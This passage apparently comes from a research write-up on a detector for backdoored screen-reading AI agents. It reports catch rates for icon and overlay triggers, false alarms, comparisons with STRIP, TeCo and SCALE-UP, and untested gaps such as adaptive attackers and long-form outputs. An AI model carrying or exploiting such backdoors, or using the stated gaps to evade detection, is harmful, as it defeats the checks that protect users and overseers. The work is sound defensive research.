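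At a target false alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught at least 99.9% of triggered steps for three of the backdoors, 96.2% for the randomly placed icon and 89.8% for the full-screen overlay. The measured false alarm rate was 0.6% to 0.8%. These detection rates include only steps on which the attack worked, while the STRIP figures include all triggered steps, but that difference is far too small to explain STRIP's low results.

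The researchers chose the scoring formula after seeing results for these five backdoors, which may have made it look better than it is. They then tested the same formula on two new backdoored agents, where it caught 97.5% on the first and 88.3% on the second. Measuring the decision state's distance from normal alone caught 99.8% on the first but only 30.1% on the second. So the extra tests helped most with the second agent, whose trigger left the state looking fairly normal.

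The detector made clean steps take about 10% longer, since most steps need only the first check. TeCo took 13 to 15 seconds per step, compared with 0.65 seconds for the agent itself, and caught at most 0.6% of triggered steps for any of the five backdoors.

False alarms add up over a task. If each step has a 0.7% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a task of 20 steps has a 13% chance of at least one interruption:

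1 − 0.993²⁰ = 0.13

An agent without a backdoor can also trigger an alarm. The detector responds when part of the screen determines the agent's action, and a misleading pop-up can do that. Stopping the action may be right in both cases, but replacing the agent would help only if it has a backdoor.

Unlike STRIP and SCALE-UP, the method needs the network's weights. The researchers also found that it needs about 400 clean steps to set its thresholds reliably. They did not test it against an attacker who knows how it works. They tested it only on agents that return short actions, so it is unclear how well the same approach would detect a backdoor that changes a few sentences in a long answer.
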